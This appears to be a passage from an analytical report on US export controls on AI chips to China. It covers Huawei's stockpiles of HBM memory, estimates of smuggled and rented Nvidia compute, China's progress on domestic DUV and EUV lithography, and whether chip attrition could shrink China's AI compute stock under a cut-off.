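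Epoch AI relies on a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. On that basis, Huawei could use Chinese HBM alone to make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, slightly more than it makes in 2026 with HBM from all sources. In an optimistic scenario, it could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030. Because both firms use the same forecast for CXMT, their agreement about the next few years is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

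### How much can a warned target store?

Huawei has now lived off three stockpiles, and the warning it had before each one was different.

| Stockpile | Warning | Size, in months of normal use | Ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processors | a year from the Entity List; no new orders once the rule took effect | about 6 | 2022, after two years of rationing |
| AI processor dies | none needed, since the purchases were secret | about 24 | by mid-2026, by SemiAnalysis' forecast |
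| HBM | four months from press reports, then one month in which sales were still legal | 17 to 22 | during 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate |

The estimate of how many months the HBM would last assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and kept building chips at its 2025 rate. The three cases suggest that a large, well-funded target can store half a year to two years of supply. The amount seems to depend less on the length of the warning than on whether suppliers can still take orders. The phone rule stopped new orders immediately and left Huawei with the smallest stock, while the HBM restriction allowed a month of unlimited buying.

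A target preparing for a cut-off today might stockpile less than Huawei did, because Samsung no longer has unwanted HBM to sell. Stored parts also limit their owner to old designs. Huawei's stockpiled HBM does not fit the 950DT, so it could only go into more 910Cs, a chip from the previous year. But a state could start years in advance, and it could store finished AI chips as well as parts.

HBM ran out first, although it is not the hardest part to make. It does not need EUV, but nobody in China was making it in volume when the restriction came, whereas SMIC could make adequate processors even without EUV. A controller that wants quick results should therefore look for the part with the fewest suppliers inside the target country. That advantage is temporary. Chinese factories took about three years to replace TSMC's phone processors, and if the forecasts for CXMT are right, they will have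 taken about four to replace HBM imports.

Once the stockpile runs out, the supply of new chips shrinks but does not stop. Ascends that use Chinese memory would alone add the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2026. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, that is enough to replace every failure in a stock equivalent to 10 million H100s, which is more than two fifths of what Nvidia will produce this year.

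## Chips that still get through: Nvidia hardware in China since 2022

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use Nvidia chips that they bought under American rules, got from smugglers or rent in data centers abroad. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since October 2022. But in 2025, smuggling alone probably added about five times as much computing power as China would have lost to chip failures at a 5 percent attrition rate.

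### Four years of changing rules

The first controls covered chips above certain performance limits, which the Commerce Department tightened in October 2023. Chinese buyers turned to Nvidia's H20, which stayed within the new limits. They imported almost $18 billion worth of the chip between its introduction in 2024 and April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington began to require a license for the H20 that April but relented in July. By then Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it restricted H20 imports itself.

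In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, which is as fast as an H100 but has more memory. A January 15, 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial for export license applications with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could have allowed up to a million chips into China.

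In July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. Each company reportedly had an American license for up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them in November, although it still had American approval (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

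Chinese companies could get chips more easily outside China. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a worldwide licensing system it had inherited, and Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could then buy advanced chips. An industry source thought hundreds of thousands may have reached them within a year, according to investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026). The Commerce Department closed this loophole on May 31, 2026, but let legitimate data center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted.

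A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to supply chips to a data center anywhere abroad that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so a data center can still serve Chinese customers with about 760 of them. Running at full speed, that many H100s would reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about 15 days.

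### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one of the first detailed estimates for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS 2025). They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 140,000 chips for 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. As a check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call the marketplace data patchy and probably unreliable.

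Epoch AI later estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing outside China, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling raised the total to 530,000. Epoch AI then estimated sales inside China, much as Grunewald and Fist had done, and got 700,000. Its combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of the 660,000 arrived in 2025, three times as many as in 2024.

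The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the missing chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but in the indictment they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

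The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100 equivalents, but its estimate starts from Grunewald and Fist's figure, so it isn't a fully independent check. Customs records are more independent. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the gap consists of AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100 equivalents reached China through Malaysia alone.

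The flow does not seem to have shrunk in 2026. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), finds at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade this year. It infers from the servers' average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000 that many of them contain AI chips. At the Supermicro prices, $11 billion would buy about 600,000 H100 equivalents, but some of the servers were probably ordinary and some may have stayed in Southeast Asia.

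SemiAnalysis also estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. If that includes servers and cooling, it corresponds to 1.1 million H100 equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 1.9 million if all were B200s. Epoch AI's 660,000, plus another 600,000 for 2026, falls within that range. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its figure, so outsiders can't easily check it.

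Investigators have documented far less. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Enforcement has recently become stricter, and Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. It is too early to know how much this will reduce smuggling.

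### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can also train a model on chips in Malaysia or the United States without importing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) describes cloud access as the easiest option for companies that cannot buy chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports signs that every leading Chinese model was trained on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centers outside China.

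No direct count of rented chips exists. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including rented ones, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.9 million were inside the country at the end of 2025, of which some 1.2 million were made in China or bought legally and 660,000 were smuggled. The difference suggests that Chinese companies rent about 0.9 million.

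Grunewald's more recent work points to a similar number of remotely accessed chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Half of 2.8 million is 1.4 million, and subtracting the smuggled chips leaves about 0.7 million. Both calculations are crude, and the true figure could be a small fraction of this or more than twice as high. Even twice this figure would fit within the world's commercially rentable supply, which *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts at about 9 million H100 equivalents.

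The table brings the estimates together.

| Source of Nvidia chips | H100 equivalents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| H20s bought legally, 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | import value |
| H200s sold under license, latest quarter | about 80,000 | $2.4 billion at an assumed $30,000 each |
| Smuggled, through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | alleged diversions and sales in China |
| Rented abroad | 700,000 to 900,000 | difference between other estimates |

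The H20 has only about 15 percent of an H100's computing speed but more memory bandwidth, so it is good at running trained models.

Rented chips are the only ones the controller can take away. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a license or end the service. If all of them ended it, China could lose a quarter to a third of the compute it can access within three months. Wear-out at 5 percent a year would take about six years or more to remove as much. Data centers that ignore the deadline face "future export restrictions", so the United States is using its control over replacements to make foreign companies cut off Chinese customers.

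The rule has already had some effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Jing Yang of The Information thinks the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on (interview in Leong, *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, 2026). But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

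### A larger stock but a smaller share

China's stock of AI chips has grown under the export controls. H20 imports and smuggling in 2024 and 2025 account for about 860,000 of the 1.9 million H100 equivalents in the country at the end of 2025. Even without counting anything Huawei added, the stock must have nearly doubled in those two years.

China's stock of AI computing power probably grew by another 80 percent in 2026. Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, smuggling might add 600,000, and licensed sales perhaps 80,000. After chip failures, China would end the year with the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s. The smuggling figure could easily be wrong by half, but the stock would still have grown by more than 60 percent.

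China's share of world compute is probably falling. Its 1.9 million H100 equivalents were about 9 percent of the world's roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Nvidia alone is adding about 23 million in 2026, which would bring China's share down to about 8 percent. The true share is probably lower, because that calculation leaves out Google's TPUs. Epoch AI counts 2 million H100 equivalents of TPUs shipped in the third quarter alone. Counting smaller Chinese chipmakers would raise China's share slightly.

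Earlier figures are less reliable. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which maps known AI clusters, puts China's share at 10.8 percent and notes that computing power was more evenly spread before 2020. Such data omits undisclosed clusters. Part of any decline in China's share comes from the American building boom, which would have happened without export controls. The controls have therefore reversed the spread of computing power at most in relative terms, which would not be enough for MIRI's plan.

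### What a cut-off costs the controller

Exports bring in money for both companies and the government, which gives the government a reason to keep issuing licenses. The H200 deal gave Washington a 25 percent tariff on each sale, which would be $600 million on $2.4 billion of sales. If China had bought the million chips that the Institute for Progress thought possible, at $30,000 each, the tariff would have raised $7.5 billion.

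Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 exports faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. His agency released the remote-access rule in November, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Even if the controller is a single country, its departments may want different things.

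Nvidia has more at stake. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rule to cost the company $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said overall revenue would not suffer because other customers were waiting for chips. A cut-off costs the seller little during a shortage, since others will buy what the target cannot, but once supply catches up, every refused sale is lost revenue.

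### Does selling keep China dependent?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the United States should keep selling to China. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market is "a disservice to our country". Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch. If Chinese developers keep buying Nvidia's chips, Huawei earns less and has fewer programmers improving its software. A controller could also favour continued sales because a later cut-off would do more harm to a country without its own chip industry.

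Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen, as Huang feared. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts it at about 90 percent before the controls, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* puts it below 60 percent now. The controls surely helped Huawei by restricting its strongest competitor.

But reopening sales has not reversed the trend. Technopolis News reports that Beijing was refusing most H200 deliveries before Nvidia stopped them, and cites Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who thinks Beijing would rather create demand for China's own chip industry. The Institute for Security and Technology saw no sign that licensed sales were changing China's push for self-sufficiency. Huawei's sales are also limited by a memory shortage rather than by weak demand, so for now it could probably sell everything it makes even if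 Nvidia returned.

Each chip sold stays useful for years. At an annual attrition rate of 5 percent, 60 percent of a shipment still works after ten years. A million H200s would have increased China's stock at the end of 2025 by half, or replaced about ten years of its failures. Newer chips would matter more. The Institute for Progress calculated that a cluster of B30As, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia designed for China, would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's best chips. It expected exports on that scale to shrink the American lead dramatically.

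If the aim is to keep customers dependent, renting works better than selling. Customers still get used to Nvidia's software, but they keep none of the rented chips when the controller ends the arrangement. They do keep any model they trained, so renting suits a controller worried about future computing power better than one that wants to prevent a dangerous model now.

### Leakage against failures

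The table applies the attrition rates recorded on Titan and later clusters to China's stock at the end of 2025, and compares the resulting failures with the 480,000 H100 equivalents that smugglers probably brought in that year.

| Attrition rate | Yearly failures in a stock of 1.9 million | Smuggling as a multiple of failures | Stock that this smuggling could sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 38,000 | 13 | 24 million |
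| 5 percent | 95,000 | 5 | 9.6 million |
| 10 percent | 190,000 | 2.5 | 4.8 million |

Epoch AI's lowest plausible figure for 2025 is 189,000, about the same as the number of failures at the highest rate. Even in the unlikely case that both figures are right, the stock would only hold steady, and that leaves out Huawei's production. With 3.4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, China would lose about 170,000 a year at the middle failure rate. Its total inflow in 2026 was about nine times that, so the controller would have to stop almost 90 percent of it before the stock began to shrink.

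A stricter regime could let far fewer chips through. For most of these four years, the United States let companies in Southeast Asia buy freely and tried to catch diverted chips afterward. A coalition that followed every chip from the fab to an inspected data center, as Scher and colleagues propose, would leave smugglers fewer chips to divert. It would still need to be very thorough. Even if China made no chips and the coalition stopped nine tenths of the smuggling seen in 2025, the 48,000 H100 equivalents still smuggled in each year could sustain a stock of almost a million.

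## Building substitutes: China's lithography machines and advanced fabs

Even if a controller stopped every smuggled chip, China would still have the chips it makes itself, which it makes without EUV lithography machines. In 2019 the United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI Futures Project, reports that none has entered the country since.

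Governments restricted DUV machines much less. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, and Chinese fabs can still buy the NXT:1980Di, an ASML model capable of 7-nanometer production. Some advanced models are off limits only to particular Chinese companies. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that Chinese chipmakers were buying such machines aggressively.

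SMIC can therefore make AI chips under today's rules. Under a complete cut-off, it would eventually need Chinese machines, parts and chemicals, and China is much further behind in making those.

### Printing one layer in several passes

With k₁ at 0.28, close to the practical minimum, the Rayleigh criterion gives the narrowest line an immersion DUV machine can print in one exposure, in nanometers:

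0.28 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 40

The gap between two lines has to be about as wide, so the pattern can repeat every 80 nanometers at best. The finest wires in a 7-nanometer-class chip repeat about every 40. (The 7 is a trade name rather than a measurement.)

To print such wires, engineers split the layer's pattern between two masks, putting neighboring wires on different masks. The lithography machine exposes the wafer through the first mask, and an etching machine cuts those lines into a hard film on the wafer. The fab then coats the wafer with light-sensitive material again and exposes it through the second mask, whose lines fall in the gaps between the first set. After a second etch, the film holds the whole pattern, and a final etch transfers it to the layer below.

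Another technique needs only one exposure for the lines themselves. The fab deposits a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then dissolves the line, which leaves two narrow walls. Doing this twice turns one line into four. But the method produces only regular parallel lines, so the fab needs additional masks to cut them to length.

Each extra pass takes up time on the lithography, coating and etching machines, so a fab needs more of them to produce the same number of wafers. Each pass can also introduce errors. If wires 20 nanometers wide should sit 20 nanometers apart, a second pattern that lands 5 nanometers off narrows the gap on one side of every wire by a quarter. Lee quotes the analyst Samirul Ariff Othman, who lists alignment errors, defects and lower yields as the consequences of working without EUV. If each of 30 extra steps ruined 1 percent of the chips, only 74 percent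 would survive.

Multiple patterning can also increase transistor density only so far. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC's next process should be only 20 percent denser. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030.

### From wafers to AI chips

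One serious defect usually ruins the die it lands on, and a large die is more likely to contain one. Yield, the share of dies that work, therefore falls exponentially with size:

Y = e^(−AD)

A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Huawei seems to have designed its latest chips with smaller dies to improve yield. Epoch AI puts the dies in the Ascend 910C at about 665 square millimeters each and those in the Ascend 950 at about 400. If 30 percent of the larger dies worked, about 48 percent of the smaller ones would work on the same process.

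Nobody outside SMIC seems to know its actual yield. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that only about one in five of the AI chips SMIC makes for the Chinese designer Cambricon meets specifications. A Korean press report, reposted on the SemiWiki forum as *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, expected SMIC's 5-nanometer process to have a yield of about 30 percent and prices 50 percent above TSMC's. This evidence is weak, but both yields are far below the more than 60 percent TSMC achieved in test runs of its 2-nanometer process.

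Estimates of how many wafers China can process differ even more. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February Nikkei report that put 7nm and 5nm output below 20,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. Output can fall short of capacity, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, may add several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

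A calculation from the low end of these figures shows how many AI chips they imply. A wafer is 300 millimeters across, so the number of 400-square-millimeter dies it can hold is about

π × 300² / (4 × 400) − π × 300 / √(2 × 400) ≈ 143

where the second term removes the incomplete dies at the edge. Suppose China processes 20,000 advanced wafers a month and gives half of them to Ascends, the share that Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* also uses. That is 120,000 wafers a year. At a yield of 30 percent they contain

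120,000 × 143 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1 million working dies

Each Ascend 950 contains two dies. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, about 2.1 million remain, with the computing power of roughly a million H100s.

Huawei doesn't plan to make nearly that many. A Bloomberg report carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* put the company's 2026 goal at up to 1.6 million dies, some of them from inventory. Memory is the tighter limit for Huawei, and phone processors and other AI chips compete for the same production lines. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chip designers than their design skill.

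It takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, according to a JPMorgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If a cut-off closed SMIC's lithography lines, wafers that had already passed through them could keep supplying chips for months.

Beijing wants to make far more advanced wafers. Nikkei's sources describe a goal of 100,000 a month within one to two years, and some mention another 500,000 by 2030. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month on all its lines, old and new. Nikkei doubts that China can get the equipment for such an expansion. China can buy some of it from ASML as long as exports of DUV machines remain legal. If those exports were banned, China would have to build its own.

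### China's first immersion DUV machines

On July 27, 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started to manufacture immersion DUV machines (*China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*). Two days later, a Reuters report in The Straits Times named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Aishengna is state-owned, was founded in August 2023 and has no website. It absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's leading lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker.

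The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). If both companies meet their targets, ASML will still make eight or nine machines in 2027 for each Chinese one. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) uses the same figures for 2026.

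The figure of five machines has some support beyond the original report. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on July 30 that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that testing in fabs had begun, whereas Reuters had described delivery as still to come. The figure of 20 for 2027 seems to come only from The Information, so articles that repeat it don't make it more certain. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT are to receive the first machines, so some will probably make memory instead of processors.

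Reuters' source said the machines need further testing and remain far from ASML's standard. They can print 28-nanometer-class chips in a single exposure. Making 7-nanometer chips with them would require multiple patterning, which depends on the machines holding their alignment hour after hour, and nobody has reported that they can do this. When ASML's shares fell on the news, JPMorgan's analysts similarly argued that a handful of working machines is little evidence of yield, speed and reliability over thousands of production runs.

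Aishengna also depends on Japan for some critical parts, and supplier delays have limited its output this year, according to ChinaTechNews. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, may be a more serious weakness. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the resist for immersion DUV, according to both James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project warns that machines running on Japanese resist would remain vulnerable to export controls.

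That vulnerability extends to the ASML machines already in Chinese fabs. A lithography machine can work for decades, but a fab uses up resist every day, and most resists expire within about a year. By withholding resist, a coalition that included Japan could therefore interrupt Chinese production much sooner than one that only withheld machines, at least until Chinese chemical companies learned to make a substitute. China's chip industry has other weak points too. TrendForce reports that leaders of the industry wrote in a Chinese journal that the United States has tried to contain them in design software and silicon wafers as well as manufacturing equipment.

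### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers, working under aliases, had completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's design, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). They used parts from older ASML machines as well as export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip.

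The government leads the project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. About 100 recent graduates work only on reverse-engineering components. The official goal is to make working chips by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. Reuters' report relies on unnamed sources. According to Asia Times, the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, attacked the report as a sign of Western anxiety but didn't deny that the laboratory exists.

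One remaining problem is the power of the light source. A dimmer source takes longer to expose each wafer, so with other settings equal, a machine with a tenth of the power processes roughly a tenth as many wafers an hour. Asia Times reports that ASML's best sources produce close to 600 watts and a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology around 100. Harbin's method, which runs an electric discharge through vaporized tin, is hard to scale up, and manufacturers mostly use it for inspection.

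A second group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, heats tin droplets with a solid-state laser instead of the carbon dioxide laser ASML uses. In 2025, the group reported converting 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light. The commercial standard is 5.5 percent, so Lin's method would need about 1.6 times as much laser energy for the same light. He expects to reach 6 percent eventually. China has a strong solid-state laser industry, and using these lasers also avoids patents on ASML's approach.

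Mirrors are even harder to make, and Reuters' sources say they are the main reason the prototype lags behind ASML's machines. Even an excellent EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and the beam bounces off roughly ten of them, so the share that reaches the wafer is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. With mirrors that reflect 65 percent, it would be 1.3 percent, which would cut the machine's speed by more than half. Any bump in a mirror also blurs the pattern. China has found no replacement for Zeiss, which supplies ASML's mirrors.

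The machine would also have to run reliably for months while vaporized tin settles on the mirror nearest the light source. Many such faults show up only when engineers run thousands of wafers in a working fab.

More recent news has been about components. In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source that it says contains 90 percent Chinese parts. It produces 15 watts, about a fortieth of the output of ASML's best sources, and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. The high share of Chinese parts may matter more than the power, because a machine assembled from ASML's old components can't be built in large numbers.

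In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviewed two Korean professors of materials science who were unimpressed by China's reported progress. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University said a Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection could also claim to have printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for chip production. He suspects China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University added that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results.

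### Forecasts for different milestones

Forecasts of Chinese lithography look further apart than they are, because the forecasters have different achievements in mind.

| Forecast | Chinese DUV | Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters' sources on the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | none given | working chips by 2028, more realistically 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | machines made entirely in China by 2030 | pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
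| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | large-scale 7-nanometer production, 2032–2038 | large-scale 5-nanometer production, 2037–2044 |
| UBS, September 2026 | high-volume production in two to five years | unlikely within ten years |

The UBS forecast in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) places China roughly where ASML stood in 2004, some 15 years before EUV reached mass production. Patel's forecast sounds much bolder, but the AI Futures Project points out that ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. Both forecasts could therefore be right, Patel's about 2030 and UBS's about the following years.

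The AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. It judges that the Yuliangsheng machine SMIC was testing in 2025 resembled ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped a model capable of 7-nanometer production 8 years later, and TSMC began selling 7-nanometer chips 11 years later. At the same pace, China would reach that point between 2033 and 2036. For EUV, the group compares the Shenzhen prototype with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which gives a range of 2037 to 2039. A separate calculation compares the pace of whole industries and widens both ranges to those in the table.

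The group was predicting large-scale 7-nanometer production on Chinese machines, so the first five DUV machines, which are untested, don't contradict its forecast. ChinaTechNews presents them as an embarrassment for the forecast, which was a month old at the time.

One company's history is a weak basis for a forecast. China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as its experiments with xenon instead of tin. It also has former ASML staff, a state fund with $48 billion to invest, and possibly AI systems that speed up the engineering. But its suppliers have far less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, and its chipmakers have avoided Chinese lithography machines because ASML's give better yields. The AI Futures Project expects progress to depend largely on whether fabs use the machines.

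A complete cut-off would end that reluctance, because fabs would have no better machine to buy. A similar shift is under way with other equipment. The Chinese memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 restrictions, and TrendForce reports that its fabs are now moving toward mostly Chinese tools. A controller that stops selling DUV machines should therefore expect substitutes somewhat sooner than ASML's history suggests. The early 2030s seem a reasonable guess for 7-nanometer production on Chinese machines. Chinese industry leaders have proposed having a fully domestic 7-nanometer line in trial operation by 2030, when the current five-year plan ends.

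Sceptics have underestimated how quickly China could get something working. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, and in April 2025 that it would need "many, many years" to build EUV technology. The prototype was probably finished by then. Before Reuters disclosed it, CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* called EUV machines "firmly out of reach" for China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* described 800,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000.

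Yet none of these sceptics has been wrong about large-scale production. China still has no EUV machine that makes chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026, it would have about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, which is close to Epoch AI's current estimate.

Optimists have mostly underestimated how long it takes to get from a prototype to a product. SMEE built a prototype for 90-nanometer chips in 2011 and has yet to sell it commercially. One of its shareholders announced a 28-nanometer machine in December 2023 and promptly deleted the post. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine at a factory in Dongguan, but in August 2026 James still described a prototype that had not made any chips. That record is a reason for caution about the forecasts in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma,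 2026), a Global Times article quoting observers who call China's switch to its own chips irreversible and expect much greater breakthroughs within three years.

### Enough to replace what fails

Most of these forecasts are about whether China can catch up with TSMC or Nvidia, but to survive a cut-off, a target only has to make enough chips to replace the ones that fail.

China will have the equivalent of about 3.4 million H100s at the end of 2026. At a yield of 30 percent, one SMIC wafer produces about 17 finished Ascend 950s, which together have the computing power of 8.6 H100s. The table shows how many wafers a month China would need to keep its stock steady.

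| Attrition rate | Yearly failures, in H100 equivalents | Wafers a month at 20 percent yield | At 30 percent | At 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 68,000 | 990 | 660 | 400 |
| 5 percent | 170,000 | 2,500 | 1,650 | 990 |
| 10 percent | 340,000 | 5,000 | 3,300 | 2,000 |

Replacing worn-out chips would take about a twelfth of the lowest estimate of China's advanced output in the middle case, and a quarter in the worst case. China can make these replacements with machines it already owns, provided it can keep them running and get the chemicals and memory it needs. An absolute reversal would therefore require the coalition to stop production at existing fabs.

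If China lost its ASML machines, it would need few of its own. Suppose a 7-nanometer wafer needs 40 exposures on an immersion machine, and a Chinese machine manages 100 exposures an hour and runs half the time, well below ASML's standard. Each machine could then process about 900 wafers a month. Two would cover the middle case and six the worst one. Twenty, the reported goal for 2027, could process 18,000 wafers a month, close to the lower estimate of what China processes now. Even if these rough assumptions are too generous by a factor of three, the main obstacle is aligning patterns well enough for 7-nanometer chips, rather than the number of machines. ASML's machines took about eight years longer to achieve that alignment.

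Until then, China could make AI chips with older processes. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was a 28-nanometer chip that ran trained models at about a twentieth of an H100's rated 8-bit speed. Replacing 170,000 H100 equivalents a year would take about 3.6 million such chips, which would use far more electricity for the same work. A government that mainly wants to keep existing AI services running might accept that, but it would be a poor way to train new models.

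Few other countries targeted by a cut-off could build such substitutes. SMEE was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines, and the first Chinese immersion machines left the factory 24 years later, with help from a large chip industry that could buy foreign equipment for most of that time. A country without fabs would have to start where China did, and if it lost 5 percent of its remaining chips each year, about 70 percent would be gone after 24 years.

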